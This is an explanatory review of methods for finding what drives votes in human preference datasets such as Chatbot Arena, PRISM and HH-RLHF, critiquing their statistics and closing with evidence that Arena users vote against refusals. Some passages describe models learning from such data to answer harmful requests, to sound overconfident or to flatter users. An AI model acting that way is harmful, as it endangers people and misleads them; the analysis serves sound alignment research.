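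Some of these results reflect the dataset more than its users. Engineering and technology account for 27% of the comparisons, and the models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that both facts help explain why preferences for clear, accurate and thorough answers dominate. Clarity is likely to decide the vote when only one response is muddled, but two strong models may both give clear responses. Each preference's share could therefore differ considerably in a newer Arena release.

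### What the 89% counts

The body of the paper describes the 89% as a share of the 4,469 distinct names, which is different from variation across individuals. This description doesn't match the appendix tables, where the numbers of names in each category add up to 2,752, or 62% of the total. Perhaps the 89% counts a name every time GPT-4o used it, which would give a higher figure because the researchers dropped the rarest categories.

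Both percentages describe GPT-4o's explanations, and neither measures how people differ. The 48% for clarity, for example, could mean that about half the users always choose the clearer response, or that every user does so about half the time. In the first case, a developer personalising a model would want to know which half a user belongs to, but in the second there would be nothing to learn about the individual.

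Vodrahalli and colleagues did not group the votes by person, although the release includes anonymised user IDs. Doing so would have had limited value, because the 33,000 conversations came from 13,000 users, an average of only two or three each. Testing whether individuals differ measurably requires many more votes per person.

The word "basis" in the title also promises more than the method delivers. In mathematics, a basis is a set of vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ from which every vector $v$ in a space can be built in exactly one way:

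$$v = c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2 + \dots + c_k b_k$$

For this to work, no vector in the set can be a combination of the others. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their result with eigenfaces, a technique from 1991 that represents photographs of faces as weighted sums of a few standard images. One can rebuild a photograph from its weights and measure the error. The 21 categories are names for groups of phrases, with no vectors or weights, and nobody has shown that they are independent. Thoroughness overlaps with informativeness and is often the opposite of conciseness. The paper also calls the set "low-rank", a term for data that a few independent directions can reproduce, but it doesn't calculate a rank.

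To justify these terms, researchers could score each user on every category and check how well a few combinations of scores reproduce the differences between users. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, representing each user by a combination of preferences.

### Guessing why someone else chose

To check GPT-4o's explanations, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each rater completed 20 tasks. In each task, they saw a prompt, two responses and which response most people preferred, and then ticked any number of six possible reasons for the preference. One was the detailed reason GPT-4o had generated for that comparison. Four were reasons from other comparisons, some of which shared its category or topic, and the last was "other reason(s)".

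The raters ticked the generated reason more than 70% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ticked it more than 90% of the time on the same task. The raters ticked "other reason(s)" in only 8.35% of cases, so Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

But the generated reason had an unfair advantage because it was the only one written for the two responses on the screen. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for three concise statements that are true of both cars and computers. The options include "short and to the point" and "concise explanation of the sonnet's theme". There is no sonnet, so a rater can reject the second option without knowing anything about the user. The low figure for "other reason(s)" has a similar problem, because it shows that raters were usually satisfied with a list containing a reason written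 for those responses, and they never saw the 21 category names.

Looking only at the reasons borrowed from other comparisons avoids this difficulty. Raters ticked those from the same category as the generated reason more often than those drawn at random. This is decent evidence that the categories group similar reasons, though it doesn't show that the reasons are the users' own.

The raters also had to guess why someone else preferred a response. The instructions told them that "most people" preferred the winning response, but the dataset records only one user's vote on each comparison. A better check would use the voters' own reasons, as Movva and colleagues later did with the written explanations in Community Alignment.

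GPT-4o was also told which response won, so its explanations are hard to prove wrong. It can cite thoroughness when the longer response wins and conciseness when the shorter one does. Because the list includes both, the categories can explain almost any vote after the fact, even if they can't predict votes in advance. The paper doesn't test whether they can predict votes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had already tried to predict votes from the same Arena release. They chose 29 properties in advance, including "lengthy", "harmless" and "admit limits", and sampled 5,240 comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo assessed both responses on most of the properties without seeing the vote, and they measured length by word count. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each property affected users' choices. The model matched 78% of the votes on average.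 This may overstate its accuracy on new votes, because Li and colleagues averaged ten fits that together used every comparison.

Their results suggest that GPT-4o's explanations may give accuracy too much prominence. With everything else equal, users chose the response with fewer severe errors 63% of the time. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49%, or no preference, for minor ones. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, it chose the response with fewer severe errors 76% of the time. Users may have missed many of the errors, so a language model explaining their votes could attribute those votes to errors that only the model detected.

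The prompt asked for "the most likely stylistic reason(s)", which may also have distorted the explanations by making GPT-4o less likely to mention a response's opinions. GPT-4o evidently didn't limit itself to style, since accuracy appeared among the reasons it gave. Li and colleagues found that when a prompt expressed a subjective view, support for that view was the property users favoured most. None of the 21 categories describes agreeing with the user, so a developer checking the list for signs of sycophancy would find none.

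### Rankings for each preference

Vodrahalli and colleagues use the categories to rank models separately for each preference. They base their method on Elo, a rating system from chess in which the winner of each contest takes points from the loser. The ranking for each preference uses only the votes that GPT-4o attributed to it, whereas an ordinary Arena ranking uses all the votes.

GPT-4 ranks first overall but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 13B. Google's PaLM 2 ranks sixth overall, fourteenth for conciseness and second for diversity (offering varied options or perspectives). The rankings also list Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the votes date from 2023 and Anthropic released both models in 2024, so these names must be mistakes for earlier Claude models.

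These rankings are easy to misread because GPT-4o chose the labels after seeing which response won. Suppose a terse model loses 80 of 100 comparisons because its answers are too thin, and wins the other 20 because they are short. If GPT-4o attributes the losses to the other models' thoroughness and the wins to this model's conciseness, the model has a perfect record in the conciseness ranking, even though its brevity lost it four times as many votes as it gained. This may be why Alpaca 13B, which isn't among the top six overall, ranks second for conciseness. To find out whether users like a model's brevity, researchers would need to identify the more concise response in every comparison, whether or not it won.

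The rankings for rare preferences are also based on little data. Humour appears in 1.38% of comparisons, or about 250. Each comparison involves two models and the release includes 20, so each model appears in about 25 of these comparisons on average. The paper gives no margins of error for the ranks.

### Training on one preference at a time

The second use is to train a model towards a chosen quality. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this with two small models, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, training a separate copy of each for every category. They trained each copy using DPO on half of its category's comparisons and kept the other half for testing. To save computation, they used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

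A language model then judged each response against six criteria, three desirable and three undesirable. The score was the number of desirable criteria met minus the number of undesirable ones, so it could range from −3 to 3. Vodrahalli and colleagues report significant improvement for roughly 40% of the preferences. Their results table lists 17 significant changes across the 42 combinations of model and category, which is 40%, but three of these are losses, so a third of the combinations improved significantly.

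The clearest success was conciseness. Scores rose by 0.59 for Qwen2 and 0.74 for Ministral, and responses became about 60% shorter. The drop in length doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, so it is good evidence that GPT-4o's conciseness labels track a real difference between responses. Engagement and humour also improved in both models, even though each humour copy was trained on only about 125 comparisons.

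Clarity had the most training data, more than 4,000 comparisons, but Qwen2's score didn't change significantly and Ministral's fell by 0.22. Neither model improved significantly on accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that LoRA is better at changing style than at teaching facts, which fits the accuracy result but doesn't explain why Ministral's clarity score fell. Clarity may be too vague a category to train on, since it includes reasons as different as "Situational Awareness" and "Visual or Spatial Imagery".

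The experiment compares each trained copy only with the original model. Training on a random selection of Arena votes might also have made the responses more engaging, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from selecting votes by preference. No users voted on the new responses, so it's also unclear whether people who like concise answers would welcome ones 60% shorter.

### No category for refusals or safety

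None of the 21 categories concerns refusals, harm or safety, although the release contains plenty of relevant conversations. LMSYS kept many that its moderation tools had flagged as inappropriate so that researchers could study them, and Vodrahalli and colleagues don't mention removing any. Li and colleagues drew 400 unsafe prompts from the same release and found that "admit limits" was the property users liked least on them, with "harmless" also among the bottom three. "Admit limits" covers statements such as "I cannot do something", but also apologies for mistakes. Movva and colleagues' method later found a strong tendency to vote against refusals in newer Arena data.

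Vodrahalli and colleagues' method could easily hide such a pattern. They asked GPT-4o what the user wanted more of, whereas a vote against a refusal is about something the losing response did. GPT-4o may have recorded such votes as a preference for helpfulness, relevance or following instructions. It may also have named refusals in some comparisons, but the label may have been lost in the merging or fallen below the 1% threshold.

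As with ICAI, finding nothing harmful is only weak evidence that the votes are safe to train on, and the reassuring category names could even increase the risk. If the "helpfulness" comparisons include harmful requests that one model answered and the other refused, a model trained on them will learn to answer such requests. The fine-tuning experiment would be unlikely to detect this, because its judge scored responses only on criteria for the chosen preference.

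## What's In My Human Feedback: features learned from differences between responses

Inverse Constitutional AI and the 21 Arena categories both start with a language model's guess about why someone voted as they did. *What's In My Human Feedback* first finds and names the ways paired responses differ across a whole dataset, and only then checks which differences predict the votes. Movva and colleagues released the method in October 2025 and gave a talk on it at the ICLR 2026 conference. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covered six datasets and found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings of the responses could predict about votes.

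The method treats each record in a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

The first is the chance that prompt $p$ enters the dataset, the second is the chance that it comes with responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the third is the chance that the annotator gives the label $y$. Only the third involves the annotator's choice between the responses.

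A measurable preference is a feature that varies between paired responses. Whether a preference is measurable depends only on the first two probabilities. For example, a preference for religious condolences isn't measurable if no model writes them. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose.

### Step 1: finding the differences

The method begins by converting each response into an embedding, in this case a list of 1,536 numbers from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model. It then subtracts one embedding from the other:

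$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$$

Much of what the responses share, such as their topic, cancels out. The remaining numbers reflect how the responses differ, but a person can't interpret them.

An embedding reflects a text's subject and style better than its correctness. Movva and colleagues therefore removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. They also removed non-English prompts. Their results describe votes on the more subjective English conversations in each dataset.

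Next, they train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from a small stock of reusable parts:

$$e_\Delta \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_{32} d_{32}$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, a list of 1,536 numbers that stays the same for every pair in the dataset. Each $z_j$ is a number measuring how much of that direction the pair contains. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for calculating the $z$ values, to make the rebuilt difference as close as possible to the original. Only about four of the 32 $z$ values may be non-zero for a typical pair, so the network has to find directions that let it describe many pairs using only a few directions for each.

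A technique called BatchTopK enforces this limit. For a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 values furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. A pair can use more than four features if its responses differ in many ways, and fewer if they are nearly identical. After training, a fixed threshold determines which values to keep, instead of a count.

For example, suppose each embedding in the hot-dog pair has only three numbers. The plain yes (A) is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and the emoji reply (B) is (0.3, 0.6, 0.3), so the difference, A minus B, is (0.4, −0.5, −0.1). Also suppose the autoencoder has learned one direction, (1, 0, 0), for committing to an answer and another, (0, 1, 0), for emojis. It represents the pair with $z_1 = 0.4$, $z_2 = -0.5$ and zeros for everything else. The negative $z_2$ means that B uses more emojis than A. The rebuilt difference is (0.4, −0.5, 0), which is close to the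 original.

Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values, so a zero could mean either that neither response used emojis or that B used more. In practice, the network also learned each feature twice, once for each response. Movva and colleagues avoided both problems by allowing negative values.

What's In My Human Feedback also uses far fewer features than is usual. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models train autoencoders with tens of thousands of features, but here 32 predicted votes as well as 128 did. Using 128 increased the number of features that were distinct and easy to name, from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment, but reduced their share by about a quarter. A list of 32 therefore summarises the main differences in a dataset and can leave out many finer ones.

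Training minimises the sum of two errors, one from rebuilding the difference with all 32 features and one from rebuilding it with only the first eight. This encourages the first eight features to capture broad differences and the other 24 to capture narrower ones. Each dataset has its own autoencoder because the kinds of difference between responses vary from one dataset to another.

### Step 2: naming each feature

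The features don't have names yet. To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs that score in the top 5% for that feature and writes a short description of what distinguishes the responses. For the second feature in the example, it might write "uses emojis". GPT-5 does this with five different sets of pairs, which gives five candidate names for each feature.

The prompt asks for a description of response A, even when the obvious difference is something in response B, so some features have negative names, such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions". A preference for that feature is a preference against responses that emphasise tech solutions.

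A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then tests each candidate name on 300 other pairs where the feature isn't zero. Given the name but not the feature's value, it outputs +1 if the name fits A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if neither. On the hot-dog pair it should output −1, which agrees with the negative $z_2$. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these outputs and the feature's values, and Movva and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest fidelity. They then discard any feature whose best name doesn't have a statistically significant correlation, using a stricter threshold than usual because they test many features at once.

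On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. A name can pass without being accurate, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is significant even under the stricter threshold. The average fidelity was 0.33. Even a perfect name would score below 1, since the feature's values vary continuously and the model can give only three answers, but many names probably describe their features only loosely.

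### Step 3: testing which features predict votes

The votes now enter for the first time. For each named feature, the method fits a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $y = 1$ means the annotator chose A, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the curve that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The baseline $\alpha$ is A's advantage when the other terms are zero, and should be small because the researchers shuffle which response is called A. The length difference $\ell_\Delta$ is A's word count minus B's, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The researchers mainly want to estimate $\beta_j$, the effect of feature $j$ on votes between responses of equal length. Before fitting, they rescale $z_j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ to have a mean of 0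 and a standard deviation of 1.

Raising $z_j$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{\beta_j}$. The paper states that the increase multiplies the *log-odds*, which must be a mistake. When the contest is even, the log-odds are zero, so multiplying them would change nothing and no feature could make either response more likely to win.

Suppose emojis have $\beta_2 = -0.3$, the hot-dog pair's $z_2$ is two standard deviations below the mean, the responses are equally long, and $\alpha$ is zero. The formula gives $\sigma(-0.3 \times -2) = \sigma(0.6)$, so the plain yes has a 65% chance of being preferred.

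Coefficients are hard to compare at a glance, so Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate. They drop the pairs where the feature is zero and refit the regression using only the feature's sign, +1 if A shows the feature more and −1 if B does. The change is A's predicted win rate when A shows the feature more minus its predicted win rate when B does, assuming both responses are the same length. If the refitted coefficient for emojis is −0.4, A is predicted to win 40% of the time when it has more emojis and 60% when B has more, so the change is −20 percentage points.

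A change of −20% means that emojis lower a response's win rate from 60% to 40%, not from 50% to 30%. The formula in the paper's appendix measures from a midpoint of zero, which would halve the change. But a rough calculation from the published coefficients for Community Alignment reproduces the published changes only if they cover the full gap, as from 60% to 40% here.

Controlling for length keeps a feature from looking preferred merely because it appears in longer responses. But the regressions don't control for the other features. In Community Alignment, the change for "uses narrative prose, not lists" is −48%, and for "provides unstructured narrative prose without an outline or letter template" it is −35%. These two features probably overlap, so their effects can't be added. Like ICAI's principles, the features correlate with votes but may not have caused them.

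### What PRISM and Community Alignment can measure

The first two steps need no votes, so they can show what a dataset is able to measure before anyone has labelled it. PRISM and Community Alignment make a good comparison because both asked participants to start conversations about values, yet the responses differ in different ways. These are some of the features from each, with the share of pairs in which they appear:

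| PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer rather than refusing or briefly acknowledging the prompt (23%) | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority (20%) |
| Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality (22%) | Advocates minimalist, budget-friendly traditional choices (14%) |
| Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics (20%) | Recommends off-the-beaten-path options (13%) |
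| Doesn't mention being an AI (15%) | Focuses on luxury and exclusivity (10%) |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone (10%) | Emphasises outdoor activities (10%) |

PRISM's features are mostly about tone and whether the model engages with the question. For example, when asked about abortion, one model gives information and another declines to answer. Community Alignment's features are mostly about content and values, with a few about format.

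Movva and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how each project generated its responses. PRISM sampled them independently from 21 models, with a setting that makes the wording more random. Models from different companies differ in how often they refuse, hedge and mention that they are AIs, so the two responses in a pair often differ in these ways too. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the candidate responses, so these behaviours varied little between them, while the instruction to represent diverse values made their content differ more.

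This explanation is plausible, but the two projects also had different participants and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence, because they obtained a wider range of values on the same prompts by changing how they generated the responses. A developer could run a similar test with the autoencoder by generating responses to one set of prompts in several ways and comparing the features before paying any annotators.

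Knowing which preferences a dataset can measure also helps to interpret a missing one. Annotators in Community Alignment often had a choice between a budget-friendly response and one that wasn't, and being budget-friendly changed a response's predicted win rate by 0%. They had no overall preference, though some may have liked thrift and others disliked it. None of PRISM's features concerns thrift, so we probably can't learn much about it from PRISM's votes. A list of principles that predict votes, such as an ICAI constitution, would omit thrift for both datasets, without showing whether annotators had no overall preference or the data couldn't measure one.

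### What annotators expressed

In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 named features predict votes, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM and 7 of 22 in Arena. Weak effects are easier to detect in a larger dataset, so these counts don't show that one group of annotators was more opinionated than another.

Movva and colleagues found that annotators in multiple datasets prefer direct, on-topic answers, and prefer headings and lists to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, a direct answer with practical suggestions raises the win rate by 36 points. In Arena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raises it by 19 points. Researchers had already documented both preferences, so finding them again is a useful check on the method.

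Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some, including those about refusals, point in opposite directions in different datasets. PRISM participants voted against responses that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14%), but also against those that asserted definitive opinions (−8%). They seem to have wanted the model to engage without taking sides. Findeis and colleagues' principle about neutrality covered only the dislike of definitive opinions.

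Features can also help developers spot unintended lessons in the data. In HH-RLHF, annotators were less likely to prefer responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question (−14%), perhaps because they wanted help where it was possible. A model trained on those votes could learn to sound certain regardless of how likely it is to be right, and earlier research had found that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) later proposed a training pipeline in which developers first inspect such concepts and decide which ones the model may learn.

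### How much of the votes the features predict

Movva and colleagues put all the features in one regression and measured how well it predicted votes. For comparison, they fitted a second regression on all 1,536 numbers in the embedding difference. They also trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to estimate how predictable the votes are.

The scores are AUCs. An AUC of 0.7 means that if you take one pair that A won and one that B won, 70% of the time the model gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second.

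| Dataset | Autoencoder features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

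The last column gives the paper's headline figure, 67%, which is the share of a reward model's signal that the features capture. Signal here means AUC above the chance level of 0.5. The 67% is the average of the five datasets' separate percentages. Dividing the features' average gain over chance (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) gives 65% instead. The similarity between 67% and the features' average AUC of 0.672 is a coincidence.

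Individual datasets vary widely around the average. On Arena, a few readable features predict votes almost as well as a reward model, although neither predicts them very well. On HH-RLHF, the features leave out most of the signal that the reward model picks up, so a developer who read only the feature list would have a poor idea of what a model would learn from that dataset.

Most of the gap between this method and the reward model on HH-RLHF appears before the autoencoder is applied. The full embedding difference scores 0.647, compared with the reward model's 0.789, and reducing it to 32 features lowers the score by another 0.06. A better autoencoder could recover only that 0.06. Closing the rest of the gap would require a better representation of the responses, or a model that combines the information in more complicated ways than adding it up.

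A later experiment shows how hard it is to get both accurate predictions and readable features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same autoencoder design to 27,734 response pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM, but predicted the choices of AI judges rather than people. For GPT-5.1's choices, the autoencoder features reached an AUC of 0.61. When the researchers instead trained a neural network to predict the choices from the prompt and both responses, and extracted 32 features from inside it, the AUC rose to 0.81. But at most six of those features had names that passed the fidelity test, compared with 18 from the ordinary autoencoder.

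Wedgwood and colleagues also confirmed that the autoencoder works better than principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. PCA yielded only four features with reliable names. Movva and colleagues had found nearly the same on their seven datasets, where PCA averaged 4.9 such features and the autoencoder 19.6. PCA gives nearly every pair some amount of every component, so the pairs that score highest on one may have little else in common. The autoencoder uses only a few features for each pair, which makes it easier to see what the highest-scoring pairs share.

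### Checking the features against people's reasons

Features can predict votes without resembling anything annotators had in mind. Many annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and the method never uses those explanations, so they can serve as a check. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs and asked GPT-5 whether each explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive in the pair.

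The match rate is generous because the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore whether the annotator liked or disliked a feature, so any mention of its subject counts as a match. For example, one annotator loved "the idea of an alternative lifestyle in the bohemian quarter". This matches the feature for off-the-beaten-path options, although annotators overall tended to vote against such responses (−7%).

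The random features were also a weak baseline. The two responses hardly differ on an inactive feature, so an annotator comparing them has little reason to mention it. The result is good evidence that the autoencoder finds differences people notice. The researchers could test whether these differences also influence people's votes by checking whether explanations mention active features with large effects on votes more often than active features with no effect.

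A mismatch can occur when a feature detects a real property of the text that didn't decide the annotator's choice. One annotator chose a plot outline because it was "the most structured", but the most active feature was about time management, because the outline gave a number of minutes for each part of the story.

Written explanations are also an imperfect standard. Many are short, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people are often wrong about why they made a choice.

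Finally, three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated the features in what the team calls a "sniff test". Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features from each of five datasets and kept the 47 that still predicted votes when tested alongside the others. By the median of the three ratings, all 47 were clear enough to apply to a response, and 41 were helpful, meaning that someone studying the dataset would want to explore them further. The ratings show that the strongest features make sense to specialists, but they don't show whether the features' names are accurate, because the raters read only the names.

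### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues also ran ICAI on five datasets, using the code from Findeis and colleagues, and took the top ten features from each method. They counted how many significantly predicted votes after controlling for length and for the same method's other nine features. They then repeated the count with all 20 features in one regression, so that a feature counted only if it helped predict votes beyond what the other method's features already explained.

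| Dataset | Autoencoder, tested separately | ICAI, tested separately | Autoencoder, tested jointly | ICAI, tested jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

The autoencoder clearly does better than ICAI overall, but not on PKU-SafeRLHF, where all eight of ICAI's significant features stayed significant in the joint test and only four of the autoencoder's did. Three of the autoencoder's strongest features on that dataset are slightly different wordings of helping with something harmful or illegal, and this overlap may have made each of them less likely to stay significant.

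The scoring suits the autoencoder because its ten features are those with the largest effects after controlling for length, which is close to what the test measures. ICAI ranks its principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones, without controlling for length or overlap, so two versions of the same good principle can both make its list and then fail the test. A count of significant features also doesn't show which list predicts votes better. Comparing the two methods' AUCs or reconstruction accuracy could have shown this, but What's In My Human Feedback reports neither comparison.

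The autoencoder's advantage is clearer in the features it found. ICAI produced no principle for Arena users' preference for Markdown or for unsafe responses, or for the votes against luxury recommendations in Community Alignment. Its significant principles were broader, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics". This may be because ICAI's language model sees one pair at a time and proposes a sensible reason, while the autoencoder can pick up patterns that are too odd or too faint for a model to propose from a single pair. ICAI's broad principles still predicted some votes that the autoencoder's features didn't, so Movva and colleagues suggest that the methods could complement each other.

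Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combine elements of both. A language model reads pairs of options without being shown which option people chose, lists reasons for choosing each, and condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions. The method then finds the direction in the embedding that best matches each name. They call this "top-down" discovery, in contrast to the "bottom-up" approach of finding directions first and naming them later.

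They found that for choices between films, wines or actions in moral dilemmas, the named dimensions captured about half as much of the variation between options as the best possible set of the same size, or slightly more in some cases. For language model responses, the named dimensions captured only 14% as much. The reasons a language model gives apparently miss most of the variation between responses. Some of that variation may not affect anyone's choice, but a developer looking for unexpected preferences needs a method that can search it.

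### Robustness and weaknesses

A list of features would be of little use if it changed with every run, so Movva and colleagues reran the method on HH-RLHF, once with a different embedding model and once with a different random starting point. They then matched each feature to its nearest equivalent in the other run. Most of the pairs they print are close in meaning. For example, "Refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" pairs with "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content".

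However, every feature gets matched to its nearest equivalent, even if the match is poor. With the second embedding model, a feature about withholding instructions for a "harmful or rude action" was matched to one about responding briefly without specific information. A developer would treat those two findings very differently. The paper gives no overall score for how well the lists agree, doesn't compare the features' effects on votes between runs, and tests only one dataset.

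The embedding may overlook differences of opinion. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports a test with 875 sets of three statements: an original, one that shared its vocabulary but took the opposite stance, and one that shared its opinion but used different words. Three of the embedding models rated the statement with the opposite stance as more similar to the original in 70% to 95% of cases. If two responses use nearly the same words to reach opposite conclusions, their embeddings may differ so little that the autoencoder uses its few features for other differences. The risk is uncertain, since the test measured overall similarity and an autoencoder can learn a direction that contributes little to that similarity.

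The method also does not use the prompt. A response that stresses sustainability gets much the same feature value whether or not the user asked about the environment, and $\beta_j$ averages over both cases. When Movva and colleagues added the prompt to the embedding, the average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.722. They suggest that responses often reveal what the user asked, as when one begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000".

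Letting a response's effect depend on the prompt helped slightly more, raising the average AUC to 0.726. On HH-RLHF, the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. That dataset mixes requests for help with attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so whether annotators want a full answer or a refusal depends heavily on the prompt. The prompt can therefore matter for interpreting a particular feature even if including it improves average prediction only slightly.

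The names are incomplete even when they pass the fidelity test, because a few words can't capture everything that makes a feature's value rise or fall. The feature named "Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority" raises the win rate in Community Alignment by 17 points, but the name combines three qualities, and annotators may have been rewarding only one. Movva and colleagues recommend using a name as a starting point and reading pairs across a range of the feature's values before drawing conclusions.

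## Arena users' votes against refusals, and what relabelling them changed

Arena users tend to vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any Arena feature. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowers the win rate by 21 points, and avoiding sexual or intimate description lowers it by 14.

Unlike Arena users, annotators in two other datasets appear to prefer refusals to harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers a response's win rate by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points. A developer who trains on Arena and one who trains on HH-RLHF could both claim to follow human preferences, yet their models might respond very differently to the same dangerous request.

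The conflict is smaller than it looks from the numbers, because the Arena feature covers refusals of any request, while the HH-RLHF feature covers only refusals of violent or illegal requests. Someone who wants models to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones could vote in line with both. The instructions also differed. HH-RLHF favours refusals partly because Anthropic told some workers to look for harmful responses, whereas Arena users pick the response they like better.

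On some requests, users' votes do conflict with safety. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often contained unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. The feature's other pairs are less clear. It is active in 16% of Arena pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so in over 40% of the pairs behind the 31-point drop, neither response openly refuses. Users may have been voting against evasive answers in those pairs.

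The preference for sexual content persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature, and again when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of the dislike of refusals. However, another Arena feature, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", raises the win rate by only one point, while the feature for avoiding such content lowers it by 14. These effects are hard to reconcile, so at least one of the two names probably describes its feature poorly.

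### Other preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues compared the datasets on the same 12 general features. They had GPT-5-mini read 10,000 random pairs of responses from each dataset and judge which response in each pair showed each feature more.

Flippant jokes win votes on Arena and Reddit but lose them in HH-RLHF. An informal tone, with exclamations and emojis, clearly helps on Arena, but in PRISM it is the most strongly disliked of the 12 features. Responses that take a critical stance and stress harms do well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

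The preferences in Arena and Reddit data generally conflict with those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Arena and Reddit users take part unpaid and for their own reasons, while the annotators of the other three datasets were paid. This might explain why jokes do better on Arena and Reddit, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

Developers often train one reward model on several preference datasets, where these opposing preferences can offset each other. Suppose that responses with a joke win 60% of votes in one dataset and 40% in another, with everything else equal. If a developer takes the same number of pairs from each, jokes win 50% overall and have no effect on the score under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the first dataset supplies three times as many pairs, jokes win 55%, and the reward model learns to add about 0.2 to the score of a response with a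 joke. The reward model matches neither group's preferences, and the score it gives jokes depends on how many pairs the developer happened to take from each dataset.

A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it may learn to distinguish the datasets. It could then score jokes higher on prompts that resemble Reddit posts and lower elsewhere. This would be more serious for refusals, because how cautiously a model responds to a dangerous request could depend on whether the request was worded like an Arena prompt or an HH-RLHF one. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, since standard RLHF doesn't explicitly represent disagreement.

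### Training on unaltered Arena votes

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) had already found that training a language model on Arena votes can make it less safe. They used DPO to train a separate copy of TÜLU 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, on each of 14 preference datasets. The original model's safety score was 91.8. Training on 20,465 votes from the 2023 Arena release lowered it to 67.3, and training on 34,269 votes from a 2024 release lowered it to 58.1.

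Training with DPO on the other 12 datasets never took the score below 89, and HH-RLHF raised it to 93.1, so DPO itself didn't cause the drop. The drop was smaller with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. A model trained with PPO on the 2023 votes scored 79.4.

The safety score combines two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic responses. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that look similar, and checks whether the model refuses only the unsafe ones. The lower scores could therefore reflect more toxic text, worse decisions about what to refuse, or both.

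The same votes also raised the model's instruction-following score from 44.2 to about 51 with either release, so developers have a reason to correct Arena data instead of discarding it.

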